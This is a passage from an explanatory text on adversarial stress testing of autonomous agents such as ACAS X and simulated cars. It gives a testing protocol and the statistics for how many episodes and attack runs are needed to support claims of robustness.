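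The method also assumes that weaker versions fail in similar ways, but some exploitable habits may appear only late in training. For example, an early version of the junction agent that hasn't yet learned to trust slowing cars can't be fooled by a feint, so its failures wouldn't reveal this weakness.

Adaptive stress testing searches over whole sequences of events. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft come too close. The search chose the pilots' maneuvers when they weren't following such instructions. Its reward was

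$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near collision,}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft, and $p(x\mid s)$ is how likely maneuver $x$ is in situation $s$. The distance term lets the search learn from near misses. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so among sequences that end in a near collision, the search favors the most likely one.

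The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. Given the same computing time, random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received the same instruction and so gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether near collisions were impossible in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters or the search missed them.

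A search that prefers likely sequences makes sense for finding accidents but is less suitable for finding attacks. Ordinary drivers rarely slow down and then accelerate at the worst moment, so the search would give this feint a low score, even though a hostile driver would do it on purpose. To test for exploitation, a developer should use ordinary behavior to set limits on what opponents can do, instead of penalizing every unusual move.

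### A testing protocol

The following steps combine these methods. Each is meant to catch a failure that the others could miss.

1. **Freeze the agent**, including any safety filter and the time it has to think. Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of their humanoid from different stages of training and found that later versions weren't always more reliable. A good result for one version may not apply to the next.

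2. **Define the permitted opponents and preventable violations** before the attacks begin. Otherwise the developer could dismiss every failure afterwards as unrealistic, and an adversary could run up the count by ramming a parked car.

3. **Try the attack methods on agents with known weaknesses.** If they can't find a weakness that the developer knows is there, their failure against the real agent means little.

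4. **Train fresh adversaries from several starting points.** Some could start from a random network, some from an ordinary driving policy and some from an adversary that beat an earlier version. The last kind is good at finding variants of an old attack, while the others are less tied to it.

5. **Vary what the adversaries earn reward for.** Some should earn it for violations, some for raising or lowering the agent's reward and some for both. In the earlier driving and sensor attacks, aiming directly at violations didn't always cause the most.

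6. **Plot violations against the attacker's computation.** This catches a test that stopped too early.

7. **Test the strongest adversaries again on new episodes.** If the developer picks the worst result from many noisy measurements, some of it will be bad luck.

8. **Check normal performance.** An agent can avoid violations by doing very little, as one of the car-followers did.

9. **Repeat the whole test after every defense**, with adversaries that played no part in it. As in Go, a defense may stop only the attacks used to build it.

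Human testers should work alongside the automated adversaries, since they may find attacks that the automated ones miss, as they did with language models.

### Attackers that aren't good enough

Shorter tests could easily have made several of the driving results look better than they were. New adversaries needed almost 2,000 episodes on average to cause their first collision with two of the followers in the table above. A developer who stopped after 1,000 episodes would probably have reported few collisions or none. The best follower had no collisions, but it was tested for only 2,500 episodes per adversary, not much longer than the two similar followers lasted. In Go, too, some attackers stalled against defenders that later attackers beat.

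Plotting safety violations against the computation used to train the adversary helps show whether a test ran long enough. If violations are still rising when training stops, the test is unfinished. If they have leveled off, the adversary has either found its best attack or become stuck, and more runs from different starting points can help tell which.

The plot also shows how hard the agent is to exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained adversaries in Leduc poker against a player that always folds and a more sophisticated one. The two players' exact exploitabilities were almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but the sophisticated player took longer to exploit. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) used a similar measure for simulated cars. The adversary took about 470 episodes to learn to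 hit one driving system, and then needed 22 seconds on average to cause a collision. For the other system, the figures were 890 episodes and 51 seconds.

A more direct check is to test attackers on agents with known weaknesses. Before attacking strong agents, Timbers and colleagues tested their attacker on simple players whose exact exploitability they knew or could safely assume. Against players that moved at random, it won at least 95% of the possible reward in most games. A developer could test safety attackers similarly by training a copy of the agent to fall for a particular feint, then counting how many attack runs discover it. Failure to find the feint would be a clear warning that the attackers are too weak. Success wouldn't prove that they are good enough, because a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one.

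### Violations the agent couldn't avoid

A test can also make an agent look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues found encounters in which an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just before they passed, leaving too little time for any instruction to help. Behzadan and Munir rewarded their adversary for any direct collision, so it could have scored well by ramming the other car. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which applies the method to cars, lists a tighter definition of the events being searched for as future work.

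Putting another agent in the same situation is one way to check whether a violation was preventable. Lee and colleagues did this by searching for near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. They found such cases in 10 of 2,700 starting situations. When they searched for near collisions that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X, they found cases in 22.

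For the junction, a developer could rerun each collision with several other driving policies, all of which have to make reasonable progress. If one of them consistently gets through safely, the collision was preventable. If none does, it may still have been preventable, because a better policy might have avoided it. The adversary should be free to react during these reruns. If it only replayed its original moves, it would be too easy to avoid, since it would brake or accelerate in response to a car that was no longer there.

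This check still relies on hindsight, so a developer might also ask whether a careful person would have avoided the crash. Violations that fail either test should stay in the report. If many of them follow the same pattern, the agent may be getting into positions it can't escape, like the agent entering the dead-end corridor in the pursuit game.

### How many episodes and how many attackers

Suppose an agent has no violations in 300 independent episodes against one opponent. If the true violation rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

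$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994,$$

so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, with no violations in $n$ episodes, the limit is roughly $3/n$. A budget of one violation per 1,000 episodes would therefore need about 3,000 clean episodes.

The plain imitation learner had no collisions in 120 ordinary episodes, which puts an upper bound of about 2.5% on its collision rate, but only with the lead cars in those episodes. The new adversaries averaged 800 collisions in 2,500 episodes, a rate of 32%. More ordinary episodes would have tightened the bound for the ordinary lead cars without limiting the possible collision rate against adversaries.

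This calculation also applies only after the adversary stops learning. While the adversary is learning, its behavior changes from one episode to the next, so a long period without failures can end as soon as it finds an exploit.

The number of attack runs needs a separate calculation. If a weakness exists and each run finds it with probability 0.2, the chance that ten independent runs all miss it is

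$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107,$$

or about 11%. It takes 14 runs to bring this below 5%. If each run has only a 5% chance of finding the weakness, it takes 59.

If ten runs find no successful attack, the chance that a run succeeds could still be as high as about 26%. This is the 95% upper confidence limit, $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$.

Runs that differ only in their random seed may not be independent in the way this calculation requires. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attack method can't find the weakness at all, and otherwise each run finds it with probability 0.4. A single run still succeeds 20% of the time overall, but ten runs all miss with probability

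$$0.5 + 0.5\times 0.6^{10} \approx 0.503.$$

Even a thousand runs would miss the exploit half the time, which is the main reason to vary the starting points, rewards and attack methods instead of just adding seeds.

Testing more adversaries also creates a risk of false alarms. Suppose ten adversaries each cause violations in exactly 5% of episodes, and the developer tests each for 100 episodes. The highest of the ten measured rates will typically be around 8% or 9%. If the developer then tests that adversary on new episodes, its measured rate should fall back towards 5%.

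### When to call the behavior robust

One permitted opponent is enough to show that the agent isn't robust if that opponent causes more preventable violations in new episodes than the budget allows. A claim that the agent is robust needs much more evidence, and it should state which opponents are permitted and how much computation they can use.

A convincing result for the agent at the junction, with its budget of 0.05, might look like this. The developer trains 30 adversaries with different rewards and starting points, and all their learning curves level off well before training ends. The same methods find a planted feint in most runs. Each trained adversary then meets the agent 1,000 times, and the worst causes 20 collisions, a rate of 2%. After correcting for picking the worst of 30, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is below 4%. Human testers cause collisions no more often, and the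 agent still crosses about as quickly as before in ordinary traffic.

The developer could then say that the agent stayed within its budget against strong attackers of these kinds, with up to this much computation. The claim would be useful if real attackers are unlikely to have more computation or better access to the agent. It would be weaker if they could copy the agent and attack it for months, or start from a published attack.

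The result still wouldn't prove that the worst-case cost is below 0.05, because a stronger adversary might exist. The developer should also retest whenever the agent changes, other drivers gain new abilities, or someone discovers a better attack.
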